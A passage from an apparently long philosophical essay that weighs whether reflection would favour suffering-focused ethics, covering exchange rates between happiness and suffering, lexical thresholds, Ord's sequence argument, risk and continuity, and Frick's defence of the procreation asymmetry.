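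Shulman conceded that it is currently easier to produce intense pain than intense pleasure. He thought this was because animals look for shortcuts to pleasure, so evolution has made those shortcuts hard to find. Play becomes boring, food is less delicious on a full stomach, and populations with access to alcohol evolve resistance to it. Animals don't look for ways to hurt themselves, so there was no need for similar limits on pain. He expected that with fine control over the nervous system, people could create pleasures so strong that one second of them would make up for roughly one second of the most intense pain. He added that people already accept a lot of pain for money, love or children, and asked why cousin_it would use a different standard for the boxes.

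One reasonable answer is that a woman who goes through a painful birth to have a child gets the benefit herself, while whoever is in the box of pain gets nothing from the box of pleasure. In *Is my suffering focus a bias based on unfamiliarity with superhappiness?*, Tomasik thinks it would be wrong to give Bob a one-minute headache so that Alice can have an extra ice cream she doesn't crave, but he would accept giving Bob the headache to spare Alice a two-minute one. So he is willing to make one person suffer to relieve another's suffering, but not to give another person a treat. This view doesn't depend on underestimating how much Alice would enjoy the ice cream.

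Whether the refusal would survive extrapolation therefore depends on the reason for it. Suppose one box contains 100 units of pleasure and the other 100 units of suffering, but the person choosing can only imagine the pleasure as 20. If she weighs happiness and suffering equally, she values the pair at 20 − 100 = −80 and refuses. Once she grasps the full pleasure, the total is zero and she has no reason to object. If she counts suffering three times as much as happiness, correcting the same mistake raises the total from −280 to −200, and she still refuses.

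cousin_it gave a further reason, which was that the minds in the boxes might be very unlike ours. Engineers could certainly make beings whose pleasure and pain cost the same, but their decisions might look inhuman, and people might not sympathise with them enough to give them the universe. If people gave such beings less weight, equal efficiency would no longer lead to equal value.

Shulman used two analogies to argue that unfamiliar experiences still count. In the first, surgeons give hearing to someone deaf from birth. She can now hear music, and also painfully loud noise. The pleasure and the pain are equally new to her, and Shulman thinks they count equally. The second involves pain asymbolia, a condition in which people recognise pain but don't mind it. Shulman asked whether someone with this condition should be indifferent to the suffering of people without it, or to being tortured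 the day after being cured. Presumably they shouldn't, so he concluded that the character of an experience matters, not whether we have had it ourselves.

These analogies show that unfamiliar bliss should get some weight, but they don't establish how much. The person with asymbolia can also ask millions of people what it is like to mind pain, while nobody can yet describe engineered bliss.

cousin_it's discount is less helpful to the suffering-focused side than it looks. If people give strange minds half weight, and both boxes contain strange minds, the discount applies to both and the total is 50 − 50 = 0. It produces a negative total only if the pain is in familiar minds and the pleasure in strange ones, when the total is 50 − 100 = −50. That could well be the case, since humans can already feel terrible pain, but a matching pleasure might require a very different brain. Even so, the negative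 total would reflect a preference for minds like ours, not a belief that suffering matters more than happiness.

Another participant, dogiv, thought the feeling about the two universes arose because people have experienced many kinds of extreme pain but few intense pleasures. dogiv added that the brain tends to get used to pleasure, but thought engineers could easily change this. Evidence that people get used to pleasant things faster than unpleasant ones is inconclusive, according to *Letting Go of the Negative, Holding on to the Positive?*, a paper on how people's reactions fade with repetition. One study the paper reviews found that pleasant images lost their intensity over repeated viewings and unpleasant ones did not, but the others found no significant difference.

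cousin_it remained cautious at the end of the exchange. Music and chocolate are mostly safe, but a change to the brain that affects later decisions, including decisions about further changes, could lead step by step to a person who cares only about paperclips.

### Discovery or change of values?

Tomasik develops this worry into a general reply to Shulman. He agrees that future beings could probably feel happiness at least as intense as torture. He also agrees that feeling it would probably make him care more about it, perhaps enough to trade it against torture at the rates he accepts for mild pleasures and pains. But he doesn't think this change would show that his present values are mistaken.

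Tomasik reasons that to suffer is to be motivated to end one's current state of mind, and to be happy is, plausibly, to be motivated to continue it. Feeling extreme bliss would then mean acquiring an extremely strong motivation, some of which might remain afterwards. He notices that even a good mood makes him a little more willing to let happiness outweigh moderate suffering. He considers it "almost trivial" that someone who felt stronger pleasures would care more about pleasure, just as intense patriotism would make people care more about their country and an intense desire for paperclips would make them care more about paperclips. He compares all of these changes to taking a pill that would make Gandhi want to murder people, which Gandhi would refuse because of his current values.

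Tomasik would turn down an hour of extreme happiness if it came with an hour of extreme suffering. Shulman could answer that Tomasik is choosing without ever having felt such happiness. Tomasik could reply that feeling it would change how he judges the trade, and that he has no reason to defer to his changed self.

But the same reasoning applies to torture. Someone who has only had ordinary aches might think that a minute of torture is bad but worth accepting for a year of happiness. After the torture, she thinks that no year of happiness could be worth it. If bliss changes values by creating a motivation, torture must too, because it creates an overwhelming motivation to make it stop. Before the torture, she could say what Tomasik says about bliss, that she doesn't want to become the person it would make her. Tomasik himself suffered badly from inflammation of the oesophagus as a teenager,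 and he thinks this plausibly contributed to his unusual anxiety about extreme pain. By his own standard, that part of his concern could be the lasting effect of a motivation rather than a discovery.

Tomasik would not be embarrassed by this. He thinks all moral views are biases that we choose to keep, and he chooses to keep his. But anyone can use this defence. A person with an exchange rate of 1 could use it to refuse to learn anything from those who have been through torture, just as Tomasik can use it to stay very worried about extreme suffering. An AI that extrapolated human values this way would leave them roughly unchanged, which on the survey evidence means giving suffering some extra weight on average, with a lot of disagreement.

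It would be better to separate what an experience teaches people from what it merely makes them want. Suppose the woman had predicted that torture would feel like a very bad toothache, and found it far worse. Correcting that prediction is a clear case of knowing more. Suppose instead that she had predicted the intensity correctly, but the torture left her with a terror that makes her refuse trades she used to think fair. She may have learned only that terror is powerful. Extreme bliss could likewise correct someone's prediction or leave them with a craving.

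Information and motivation may be impossible to separate in practice. Tomasik doubts that the brain keeps them separate. He points out that remembering an emotion often involves feeling some of it again, so a vivid memory of bliss might bring back some of the motivation. A memory without the motivation might be too faint for anyone to learn from it.

Another suggestion is to make thousands of copies of a person, give them different experiences, and let them advise the original. Tomasik discusses a version by Luke Muehlhauser and thinks it safer than experimenting on one brain. The advice would still depend on how many copies had each kind of experience. If most had felt bliss and reported how important it was, the rest might regard them as corrupted. The designer of the procedure would have to choose the proportions, and "knowing more" gives no guidance on what they should be.

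### Debunking in both directions

A debunking argument is an attempt to show that a belief is unreliable because what caused it is unrelated to whether it is true. Shulman's evolutionary story can be used to make one. If people are horrified by pain because horror kept their ancestors alive, their horror may be no evidence of how pain compares morally with pleasure.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out in the 2017 discussion that suffering-focused utilitarians use a similar argument. People and animals often want to go on living even at the risk of extreme pain, which might suggest that they find the good in life worth the bad. Suffering-focused utilitarians reply that evolution would have given animals a wish to live whatever the balance of pleasure and pain in their lives, so the wish is no evidence about that balance. Christiano answered that our strong aversion to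 intense suffering has a similar evolutionary origin, so it is no better a guide to moral facts than the wish to live.

Vinding suggests that people may be biased in the other direction. He cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who thinks that humans have a deep "existence bias" and will do almost anything to prolong their lives. This bias would make people reluctant to accept that suffering outweighs happiness, because that might imply that much of existence is not worth having. Vinding suggests that the existence bias may be stronger than any bias towards avoiding suffering. He also suspects that people assign positive numbers to pleasures out of habit, because they use positive and negative numbers for so much else. These are plausible guesses, but nobody has measured either bias against the one that Shulman describes, so Vinding can't conclude that people lean towards symmetry on balance.

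It is also unclear where debunking should stop. Tomasik observes that many people would dislike a universe filled with copies of one perfect moment, because they value variety. Evolution can explain this preference too, since animals that sought variety ate a better range of nutrients and explored more, but most people keep it anyway. Evolution also explains why people care about pleasure and pain, so a symmetric utilitarian who rejected every evolved attitude would have to reject her own concern for both.

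The force of a debunking argument depends on one's view of what moral judgements are about. For someone who believes in an objective morality, Christiano's comparison undermines both the horror of pain and the love of life as evidence, so she needs other arguments. An idealising subjectivist thinks people should value what their idealised selves would value, so in her view there is no independent moral truth that these attitudes could get wrong. The evolutionary story matters to her only if people who learned it would want to change these attitudes, and only some would.

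The difference in evolutionary consequences between a fatal injury and one act of sex might also explain why the worst pains are more intense than the best pleasures, but it doesn't directly explain why someone would give suffering extra weight when the intensities are equal. Anthony DiGiovanni, whom Vinding quotes, says he still gives suffering priority when the happiness is clearly more intense. And when Caviola and colleagues told participants to assume mild feelings of equal intensity, the average answer was still about three happy people for every two unhappy ones. Negativity bias might explain that result, but experiencing every pleasure wouldn't necessarily remove the bias.

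## Would reflection keep the judgement that the worst suffering cannot be outweighed?

Someone with an exchange rate of 3, or even 3,000, still believes that enough happiness can make up for any suffering. Many people doubt this about the worst suffering. In Fyodor Dostoevsky's novel *The Brothers Karamazov*, Ivan asks his brother Alyosha whether he would agree to build a world of happy people if he had to torture one small child to do it, and Alyosha says no. In Ursula Le Guin's short story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*, the happiness of a whole city depends on one child being kept in misery in a locked room. Most citizens learn to accept this, but some leave the city for good.

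Tomasik (2015), in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, describes killings in South Africa in the 1980s in which attackers put a tyre full of petrol around a victim and set fire to it. The victim might take 20 minutes to die. Tomasik feels strongly that no amount of happiness can make up for such a death. He would hold this view even if an equally strong pleasure were possible, so he believes in a lexical threshold.

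The stories about children are weaker evidence for a threshold than they seem. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), the philosopher Toby Ord agrees that there is something abhorrent about a utopia whose builders forced innocent people to suffer, but points out that it would still seem abhorrent if it contained less suffering overall than the alternative. Anyone who only wanted to minimise suffering would have to approve of that utopia. So people who refuse Ivan's offer may be objecting to using a child as a means, and might accept the same amount of suffering if it were accidental.

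Tomasik's own test avoids most of this complication. You are in an empty room with a button that would create three minds, one in torture and two in equally intense bliss. The torture doesn't cause the bliss, and you could do nothing afterwards to help the tortured mind. Tomasik finds it obvious that you shouldn't press the button, and suspects that at least half of people would agree. But refusing shows only that a person's exchange rate is above 2. Someone who believes in a threshold should also refuse when the button would create one mind in torture and a trillion in bliss.

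It isn't clear how many people would go that far. Most of Caviola and colleagues' participants would not have, but nearly everyone in Rozin and Royzman's small pilot refused a similar trade, whatever the number.

### When the sufferer would say stop

Tomasik suggests letting the sufferer decide where the threshold lies. On his consent criterion, suffering passes the threshold if, at any moment during it, no later reward would persuade the sufferer to go on. A marathon runner with aching legs keeps running because she wants to finish, so her pain is below the threshold. A man on fire would give up everything in his future to make the burning stop, so his pain is above it. Vinding defends a similar standard, the principle of sympathy for intense suffering, which gives priority to preventing suffering so intense that the sufferer finds it unbearable and believes nothing could outweigh it.

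The consent criterion helps answer what Ord considers the main argument against all suffering-focused views. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness, and the units measure how much each contributes to a person's own wellbeing. On a view that counts suffering three times as much as happiness, the trade scores 10 − 15 = −5 and counts as bad, although it would make everyone better off. The consent criterion allows the trade as long as people still agree to it while they are suffering.

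Ord thinks people trade suffering for happiness all the time. They go to the gym, work hard to buy nicer food, and sprint for the bus to get to the theatre on time. His critics doubt that these are such trades. Knutsson (2016) notes that exercise also prevents ill health and poor sleep, and Vinding adds that people who arrive late at the theatre feel embarrassment and regret (*Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*, Center for Reducing Suffering). Someone who only wanted to minimise their own suffering might therefore do everything on Ord's list.

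A greater difficulty for the criterion is that the same person can give different answers at different times. She might calmly agree to an hour of torture for a thousand happy years, beg to cancel the deal once the torture starts, and say afterwards that it was worth it. Tomasik sides with her during the torture. Her earlier self is not the one in pain, and her later self may have forgotten how bad it was, as he forgets his own worst suffering. (Some people don't come round afterwards. He mentions Dax Cowart, who suffered so badly that even in retrospect he wished someone had killed him.)

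We can't tell from Yudkowsky's conditions for extrapolation which of these selves to believe. During the torture, the woman knows more than she did before about what torture is like, so "knowing more" favours her judgement at that moment. But she can hardly think about anything except making it stop, so "thinking better" favours her judgement when calm.

Tomasik's readers also pointed out that the same reasoning applies to pleasure. Someone might feel such extreme bliss that she would accept any amount of later suffering to prolong it. If a single moment of refusal is enough to condemn torture, a single moment of enthusiasm should be enough to approve of bliss followed by centuries of pain. Tomasik accepts that someone could hold this view, and says he prefers his own because it fits his feelings about what matters. His criterion therefore can't persuade anyone who doesn't share those feelings,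 and is useful only to people who already believe in a threshold and need to decide where to put it.

Even a pinprick could pass the threshold, because someone who gets nothing in return for it has no reason to agree to it. To avoid this, Tomasik asks whether she would agree if she were going to live through all the world's pleasures and pains herself. Most people would presumably accept a pinprick on those terms, but not burning to death. He admits that people's answers would vary, and that it may not make sense to imagine one brain having every creature's experiences.

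Elliot Olds proposed a different change to the criterion. In his version, the tortured woman can either cease to exist or return to the moment before she agreed, with her brain exactly as it was. If she returned, she would make the same choice and end up in the same torture. Olds concludes that if she prefers to return, she endorses the bargain even in her agony. Tomasik expects he would choose to cease to exist, because he wouldn't want the torture to happen again.

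### From one agony to many pinpricks

Pain comes in degrees, and Ord uses this fact to argue that no threshold can be plausible. His is a sequence argument, which gets from agony to a pinprick through many tiny steps. Here is a version with invented numbers, in which 100 is the worst agony and 1 is a pain no worse than a pinprick:

1. One person suffers for an hour at intensity 100.
2. It would be worse if ten people suffered for an hour at intensity 99, which feels almost the same.
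3. It would be worse still if 100 people suffered at intensity 98.
4. After 99 such steps, 10^99 people suffer at intensity 1.
5. If each situation is worse than the one before it, the last is worse than the first. So 10^99 pinpricks are worse than one hour of agony.
6. Suppose that one happy year outweighs one pinprick. Then 10^99 happy years outweigh 10^99 pinpricks.
7. These happy years must also outweigh the hour of agony, because the agony is less bad than the pinpricks.

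The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms, so nobody could ever supply this much happiness. But a lexical threshold means that no number of happy years would be enough, which contradicts the argument's conclusion that some number would be.

Someone who believes in a threshold must reject one of the steps to avoid the conclusion. If her threshold is at intensity 90, she must say that one person suffering at 90 is worse than ten people, or even ten billion, suffering at 89, though the difference in intensity is barely noticeable. Wherever she puts the threshold, she will find it hard to explain why it isn't one step higher or lower.

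In *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism*, Alexander illustrates a drawback of giving extreme suffering absolute priority with a mugger who threatens to inflict it on one person unless you inflict suffering just short of extreme on a million others. If you hold this view, you agree. The mugger then keeps demanding ten more victims, and you would never refuse, however many there were.

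One could avoid this by applying the threshold to the total suffering in the world, so that many people at intensity 89 could together pass it. But Alexander points out that the total might then be just short of the threshold, so that one person stepping on a Lego brick would push it past. Preventing that would matter more than giving the greatest joy to millions. What you ought to do would also depend on whether somebody broke a leg 10,000 years ago, since that suffering counts towards the total.

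Raising or lowering an intensity threshold doesn't solve the problem either. If only the very worst torture passes the threshold, the view implies that any amount of slightly milder torture is acceptable to prevent a little of the worst. If a broken hip passes it, almost every decision carries some chance of suffering above the threshold, so happiness hardly ever affects what anyone should do.

### Does a threshold have to be sharp?

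Knutsson replies that nobody has to name the exact intensity at which suffering becomes unbearable. Some people are bald and others are not, but no single hair makes the difference. The line between bearable and unbearable suffering could be vague in the same way. He also rejects Ord's claim that suffering above the threshold must be "infinitely worse" than suffering just below it. Someone who believes in a threshold need only say that some suffering is worse than any number of milder pains.

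The comparison with baldness shows that we shouldn't trust an argument just because each of its steps is small, since the same reasoning would prove that a man with no hair isn't bald. But we can leave it undecided whether a man with thinning hair is bald, because little depends on the answer. If the threshold lies somewhere between 85 and 92, someone may still have to choose between preventing one person's suffering at 89 and a billion people's at 88, and knowing that the threshold is vague doesn't help her decide.

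Vinding objects that Ord assumes what he needs to prove. Ord treats the value of every good and bad thing as an ordinary number, which means that enough small goods will always add up to more than any bad. This is a fair criticism of Ord's wording, since he repeatedly describes one pain as "finitely many times as bad" as another. But the version with pinpricks above compares situations without measuring how bad they are. It requires only that each situation is worse than the one before, that "worse than" carries over from step to step, and that happy years that outweigh pinpricks one by one also outweigh them together.

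Vinding also doubts that mild pains can add up to something worse than agony. Many people who give no special priority to suffering would presumably agree that an hour of torture is worse than any number of pinpricks. They would also have to reject one of the steps, so people with suffering-focused views aren't the only ones who need to explain where the sequence goes wrong.

Aaron Bergman, who defends a form of utilitarianism with a threshold, took these replies further in 2025. Utilitarians judge actions by their consequences, care only about wellbeing, count everyone equally, add up everyone's wellbeing and prefer the best total. Bergman argues that none of this implies that happiness can always offset suffering. A utilitarian could use the two-part ranking that a lexical threshold needs, comparing catastrophic suffering first. One can also value happiness without thinking that it cancels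 suffering, a view that the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering* attributes to the philosopher Clark Wolf. These views are logically consistent, so Ord has to show that they are implausible.

To make the threshold seem less arbitrary, Bergman suggests that the happiness needed to make up for suffering rises faster and faster as the suffering approaches it. Suppose the threshold is at 100, and an hour of suffering at intensity *i* requires *i* ÷ (100 − *i*) happy years. (The formula is only an illustration.)

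| Intensity of suffering | Happy years needed to make up for one hour |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 99 | 99 |
| 99.9 | 999 |
| 100 | No number is enough |

Bergman thinks that once someone accepts that outweighing an hour of pain might take a number of happy lives too large to write down, it is a fairly small step to say that no number would be enough. A critic replied that it is a huge step. Suppose it takes 10^50 happy lives to outweigh one cluster headache, which is among the most painful conditions known. If we made the pain ten times less bad, and did this fifty times, a single happy life could outweigh what was left. If no number of happy lives could outweigh the headache, no number of such reductions would be enough.

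The steep curve doesn't help against Alexander's mugger either. By the formula, 999 billion happy years would make up for a billion people each suffering for an hour at 99.9. That number is finite, so the view still gives priority to one person at 100. In a comment below Alexander's post, Bergman answered that suffering just below the threshold might feel extremely different from suffering above it. Perhaps extreme suffering could become slightly milder again and again without ever falling below the threshold, just as subtracting 1/3 from 1, then 1/9, then 1/27 and so on never brings the result down to 0.2.

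Whether pain works this way is a factual question. Sensation sometimes changes abruptly. Most people can sit in water at 35°C for a long time, but water a few degrees above 40°C soon becomes intolerable, because nerve endings that respond to painful heat begin to fire. That is evidence of a jump from no pain to pain, but not of a second jump from terrible pain to pain that nothing can make up for.

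Bergman's critics also gave him a choice between two futures. In the first, 70 years of suffering above the threshold come before two trillion happy lives, half human and half pig. In the second, the suffering above the threshold is an hour shorter, but all two trillion lives consist of suffering just below it. His view seems to favour the second. After thinking about such cases, he wrote that he had moved partway towards believing he was wrong that some suffering can't be offset.

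### Tiny chances of agony

People drive to buy ice cream despite a very small chance of burning in a crash. If no amount of happiness can make up for burning, it seems no ice cream could be worth even the smallest risk of it. Yet hardly anyone thinks these drivers are making a terrible mistake.

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, makes the conflict precise. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences obey four axioms, we can represent each outcome by a number such that she always prefers the option with the highest average, weighted by probability. The axioms are roughly these:

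- **Completeness:** Of any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- **Independence:** Adding the same chance of the same third outcome to two options doesn't change which she prefers.
- **Continuity:** If she prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability *p*, above 0 and below 1, at which she is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives C with probability *p* and A otherwise.

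Let A be getting the ice cream safely, B staying at home, and C burning. Give B the value 0, A the value 1 and C the value −L. The average value of driving is then

(1 − *p*) − *p*L

which is positive when *p* is less than 1 ÷ (1 + L). If burning is a billion times as bad as the ice cream is good, the drive is worth it when the chance of burning is less than about one in a billion. But someone who gives burning absolute priority will refuse at any chance above zero, so her preferences violate continuity.

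The theory also connects risks with outcomes. If a billion people each take a one-in-a-billion chance of burning to death for an ice cream, on average one of them will die. Anyone who is happy for all of them to take that chance seems to accept one such death in exchange for a billion ice creams.

Everyday examples are less clear-cut than this, because staying at home has its own dangers and the driver may be escaping boredom as well as looking for pleasure. But one of Bergman's critics found a consequence that is hard to explain away. Someone choosing between chocolate and vanilla would first have to work out which flavour had the smaller chance of leading to extreme suffering, and could consider taste only if the chances were exactly equal, which they almost never would be.

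Risk can also strengthen the sequence argument. Suppose Bergman is right that suffering becomes drastically worse at the threshold. Imagine a world in which one person suffers just below it and many others are happy. Each step adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance that this person's suffering will be just above the threshold instead, and makes the happy people vastly better off. After 1,000 steps, the suffering is certain to be above the threshold. Anyone who thinks that every step was an improvement must conclude that the happiness now outweighs it. The abrupt change in suffering doesn't block this argument, because the probability rises gradually.

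Bergman responds by giving up continuity. He would reject even the first step, and he thinks any reduction in the chance of extreme suffering is worth pursuing, however small. He points out that this policy is consistent, and that nobody could lead a person who followed it through a series of trades that left her worse off by her own standards.

He also argues against accepting small risks of torture. He thinks a blissful life with a one-in-ten-billion chance of lifelong torture is worth creating only if it would be worth creating ten billion blissful lives together with one certain lifetime of torture. He finds the second option clearly unacceptable, so he rejects the first. But someone who finds the small risk clearly worth taking can use the same link to conclude that the second option is acceptable too, so the link alone gives no reason to trust one judgement over the other.

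Bergman's own reactions to small risks only partly support his view. In an earlier debate about whether to accept living the worst sort of farm animal's life in exchange for great pleasures, he said he would definitely refuse a 1% chance of such a life. At one in a million he was undecided, and at one in 100 trillion he felt that it wasn't going to happen. He explains this as a tendency to round tiny probabilities down to zero, and prefers to imagine one person suffering while 100 trillion are happy. His opponent preferred to rely on gambles, because people make risky choices all the time and should be better at judging them. Both have a point, but experience with ordinary risks may not help much in judging a risk of one in 100 trillion.

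Another reply is that accepting a risk isn't the same as accepting the outcome. A woman who drives for ice cream has agreed to a tiny chance of burning in a crash, and she can reasonably expect to come home unhurt. She takes the risk for her own benefit. The child in Omelas never agreed to anything and gets nothing from the city's happiness. These differences would explain why people put up with roads but are horrified by Omelas.

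However, this explanation depends on fairness and consent, while a lexical threshold is a claim about how bad the suffering itself is. If fairness made the difference, it should be acceptable for Omelas to choose its victim by a lottery everyone had willingly entered. The unlucky driver's agreement doesn't make burning any less painful, and by Tomasik's criterion she no longer consents once she is on fire. So people who judge the world only by how much suffering and happiness it contains can't use this explanation.

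### Would a wiser person still refuse?

Bergman's main thought experiment is a small extrapolation. He imagines a perfectly rational version of you who cares only about her own pleasure and suffering and knows exactly what every experience feels like. She will live everyone's life, so the best world for her is also the best world for a utilitarian who cares only about pleasure and suffering. Bergman asks whether she would accept 70 years of the worst conceivable torture followed by bliss until the end of the universe. He would refuse, and he doubts that being ideally rational would change his mind. If you would refuse but think your idealised self would accept, he asks what mistake she would have corrected.

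This judgement may come from insensitivity to large numbers. If ten billion years of bliss and 10^100 years seem equally inadequate, you may believe that no amount is enough, or you may just be unable to feel the difference. Ord distrusts his own reactions to cases like this, because people find it hard to feel differently about the suffering of a million and the suffering of a billion. Vinding answers that we have just as little reason to trust the feeling that many small goods can add up to outweigh agony. But in Bergman's example, the torture always lasts 70 years and the bliss can last any length of time, so grasping large numbers would make his bargain look better. This part of idealisation therefore probably counts against a threshold.

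Knowing what agony feels like would probably count in favour of the judgement that the worst suffering cannot be outweighed. Most people discuss these questions in comfort, and even those who have been in severe pain can't fully recall it. Bergman quotes a man with cluster headaches who compares the pain to someone pushing a pencil into his eyeball without stopping. On some days the man thought he would jump off his building if it went on. He didn't, because he knew the pain would end and that he would then be free of it for three to five years.

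His testimony supports both sides. During the pain, he wanted above all for it to stop, which is how Tomasik identifies suffering above the threshold. But he held on for the sake of the years without it, so perhaps he would have agreed to continue. Bergman warns against reading much into the fact that he survived, since we can't interview the people who didn't.

Someone who feels pulled both ways can give up either the principle or the judgement that conflicts with it. Vinding, a former classical utilitarian, recalls in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) that striving for consistency led him to think that the absence of sentient beings was tragic. He accepted this counterintuitive view for a time but later abandoned it. Bergman started with a threshold and became less sure of it when he saw what it implied. Their examples suggest that reflection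 can move people in either direction, though neither had anything like the knowledge that extrapolation assumes.

My guess would be worth little here, but the arguments themselves favour a compromise.

An idealised person could drop the strict threshold and keep an enormous but finite exchange rate. This is consistent with the sequence argument, since the version above ended with 10^99 happy years for one hour of agony. She would also avoid the most serious part of the objection about risk.

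Suppose someone thinks it takes a trillion happy years to make up for one second of a cluster headache. She would accept a 1 in 10^15 chance of causing that second in exchange for about nine hours of happiness, because a trillion years divided by 10^15 is a thousandth of a year. A believer in a threshold would say that no amount of happiness could justify the risk. But if a child in Omelas suffered that badly for a year, eight billion happy people would need about four billion years to make up for it. She would refuse that bargain as firmly as someone who believes in a threshold, but she could still accept a tiny risk of extreme suffering for an ordinary pleasure such as going out for ice cream.

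## Would reflection find value in creating new happy lives?

An enormous but finite exchange rate between happiness and suffering matters only if there could be enough happiness to outweigh the suffering. In most examples on that scale, the happiness belongs to people who don't exist yet. If creating happy people adds no value, their happiness can't outweigh any suffering, so the exchange rate makes no difference in those examples.

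Philosophers have defended this conclusion in two ways. Some think happiness is good for people who exist but gives no one a reason to create new people. Others think happiness is valuable only because it keeps suffering or frustration away, so it is not a positive good even for people who exist.

### From Narveson to Parfit

The procreation asymmetry is the view that we have a moral reason not to create miserable lives but no moral reason to create happy ones for the sake of their happiness. *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* calls a person happy if their life is worth living and miserable if it is not.

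*Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (Johann Frick, 2014) traces the asymmetry to a 1967 article by Jan Narveson, and its name to Jeff McMahan in 1981. Narveson later summarised it in a slogan: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

In *Should We Value Population?*, John Broome (2005) shares this intuition, though he ends up rejecting it. He finds it built into public policy. When governments make roads safer, the people they save go on to have children and grandchildren, and the wellbeing of all their descendants will usually be far greater than their own. Yet Broome knows of no economist who has counted the descendants' wellbeing when valuing road safety.

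The obvious defence of the asymmetry is that nobody misses out by not being born. But McMahan points out that a life can be good for the person who lives it, because the good things in it more than make up for the bad, without being better for her than never existing. If so, creating her benefits her. Anyone who accepts the asymmetry then has to explain why this benefit gives us no reason to act when other benefits do, and why the misery in a possible life counts against creating it if the happiness doesn't count in favour.

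In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit considered the explanation he thought best for why having a wretched child would be wrong but deciding against having a happy one would not. The explanation is that it is wrong to do what would be bad for, or worse for, the people who ever live. If a couple have a child whose life is wretched, he is one of those people, and his life is bad for him. If they decide against having a happy child, she never lives, so their decision is bad for nobody.

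Parfit didn't accept this explanation himself, and Frick describes two cases that it gets wrong. In one, we have to create either J, who will live in agony for 25 years, or K, who will live in agony for 50. On this explanation, if we create J, we should have created K instead, because we have done something bad for J, while K never lives and so doesn't count. If we create K, the same reasoning implies that we should have created J, so whatever we do is wrong. Most people would say that we should create J, who suffers less.

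The other case is what Parfit called the non-identity problem. A woman can have a moderately happy child, or conceive at another time and have a different child who will be very happy. She would sacrifice nothing by having the very happy child, and almost everyone thinks she has a strong reason to do so. But if she has the moderately happy child, this is not bad for him, since his life is worth living and he could not have had a better one. So Parfit's explanation does not show that she did anything wrong.

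### No reason, or less reason?

Frick defends the strong form of the asymmetry, under which a new life's happiness gives us no reason to create it. Under the weak form, it gives us some reason, but much less than we have to avoid creating an equally miserable life or to give an existing person the same benefit.

The difference between the strong and weak forms matters a great deal when there are many people. Suppose we could create eight people with happy lives worth 10 units each and one person with a miserable life worth −20. On the strong form, the happy lives add nothing and the total is −20. If the weak form counts the happiness of new people at a fifth of its normal value, the total is 16 − 20 = −4, and three more happy people would raise it to 22 − 20 = +2.

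So the weak form works like an exchange rate of 5 that applies only to people who don't exist yet. The strong form is closer to lexical priority, because no number of new happy lives can make up for one new miserable life. Unlike a lexical threshold, it applies even to a life that is only slightly worse than nothing.

Most survey participants reject the strong form, though their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Spears's survey is part of this evidence, but Jonas Aaron (2022) argues in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'* that confounding factors undermine it.

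### Frick's comparison with promises

If you know you won't be able to walk a friend's dog tomorrow, you have a reason not to promise that you will. But being able to keep the promise gives you no reason to make it. Likewise, lacking a working oxygen mask is a reason not to climb Mount Everest, but having one is no reason to climb it.

Utilitarians treat wellbeing as something to produce, so they see making people happier and making more happy people as two ways to get more of it. Frick objects that this is backwards, since wellbeing matters only because people matter. He notes that it would be absurd to create people just so that they could treat one another justly, and he thinks wellbeing works in the same way.

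His argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. A person's happiness matters only because she matters.
2. She matters because of properties that give her moral status, such as being able to have reasons and choose her own ends.
3. Someone who never exists has no properties.
4. So if we don't create her, her missing happiness isn't a matter of moral concern.
5. If there had been a reason to create her for the sake of her happiness, ignoring it would have been a matter of moral concern. So there was no such reason.

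The other half of the asymmetry still needs explaining. If reasons of wellbeing depend on a person's existing, how can there be a reason not to create someone miserable? Frick answers that we have a reason to make a whole conditional true, namely that if we create someone, her life is at least worth living. We can comply with this reason by creating nobody, or by creating someone and giving her a life worth living.

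If I have a reason to ensure that, if I create a person, her life is worth living, I can satisfy it either by not creating her or by creating her and making her life worth living. If a child's life would be miserable whatever anyone did, I could satisfy the reason only by not creating her, so it counts against creating her. If her life could be happy, I could satisfy it whether or not I had her, so it favours neither choice. Once she exists, I can satisfy it only by making sure her life is worth living. If the reason were instead "if I create a person, I have a reason to make her life worth living", it would arise only after I had created her, too late to count against creating her.

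Frick deals with the non-identity problem by adding that anyone who is going to create a person has a reason to choose the one for whom she can better meet the standard. The woman in Parfit's problem should therefore have the very happy child if she has a child at all, but she does nothing wrong by having none. Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, presents this as a middle way between theories that count only effects on particular people and theories that add up everyone's wellbeing. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, consider Frick's account more plausible than previous ones, though they have reservations.

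*Against Conditional Beneficence* objects to step 4. Frick accepts that the misery a person would suffer in a possible world can give us a reason not to bring that world about, even if she never exists. By the same logic, the happiness a person would enjoy in a possible world could give us a reason to bring it about. Frick looks only for someone whose loss we should regret if we don't create her, and there is no such person. But reasons can also count in favour of an outcome, and he doesn't show that reasons of wellbeing never do.

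The comparison with promises has the same weakness. Breaking a promise is bad, but keeping one is merely neutral. If the same were true of people, a wonderful life would be merely an avoided failure, which the essay calls an "appallingly nihilistic" view of the value of humanity. Aaron (2022) also rejects the comparisons with promises and justice, and denies that Frick's conclusion follows from the idea that we should benefit people for their own sake.

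Frick's solution to the non-identity problem also has a more technical problem. Suppose we can create either B or C. B would have a welfare level of 40, which is the highest B could ever have. C would have 95, but could have had 100. B's life would fully meet the standard for B, while C's would fall slightly short of the standard for C, so Frick's rule seems to favour creating B. By the same reasoning, we should create perfectly contented worms rather than almost perfectly happy people. Frick could avoid this by judging every life by the same standard. But then a happy chicken's life would fall short because it isn't a human life, and it's hard to see why anyone should regret that for the chicken's sake.

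Frick shows that someone can be neutral about creating happy people without contradicting herself about which choices are right, but he doesn't show that it is a mistake to welcome a new happy life for its own sake.

### No child, a child at 10 or a child at 50

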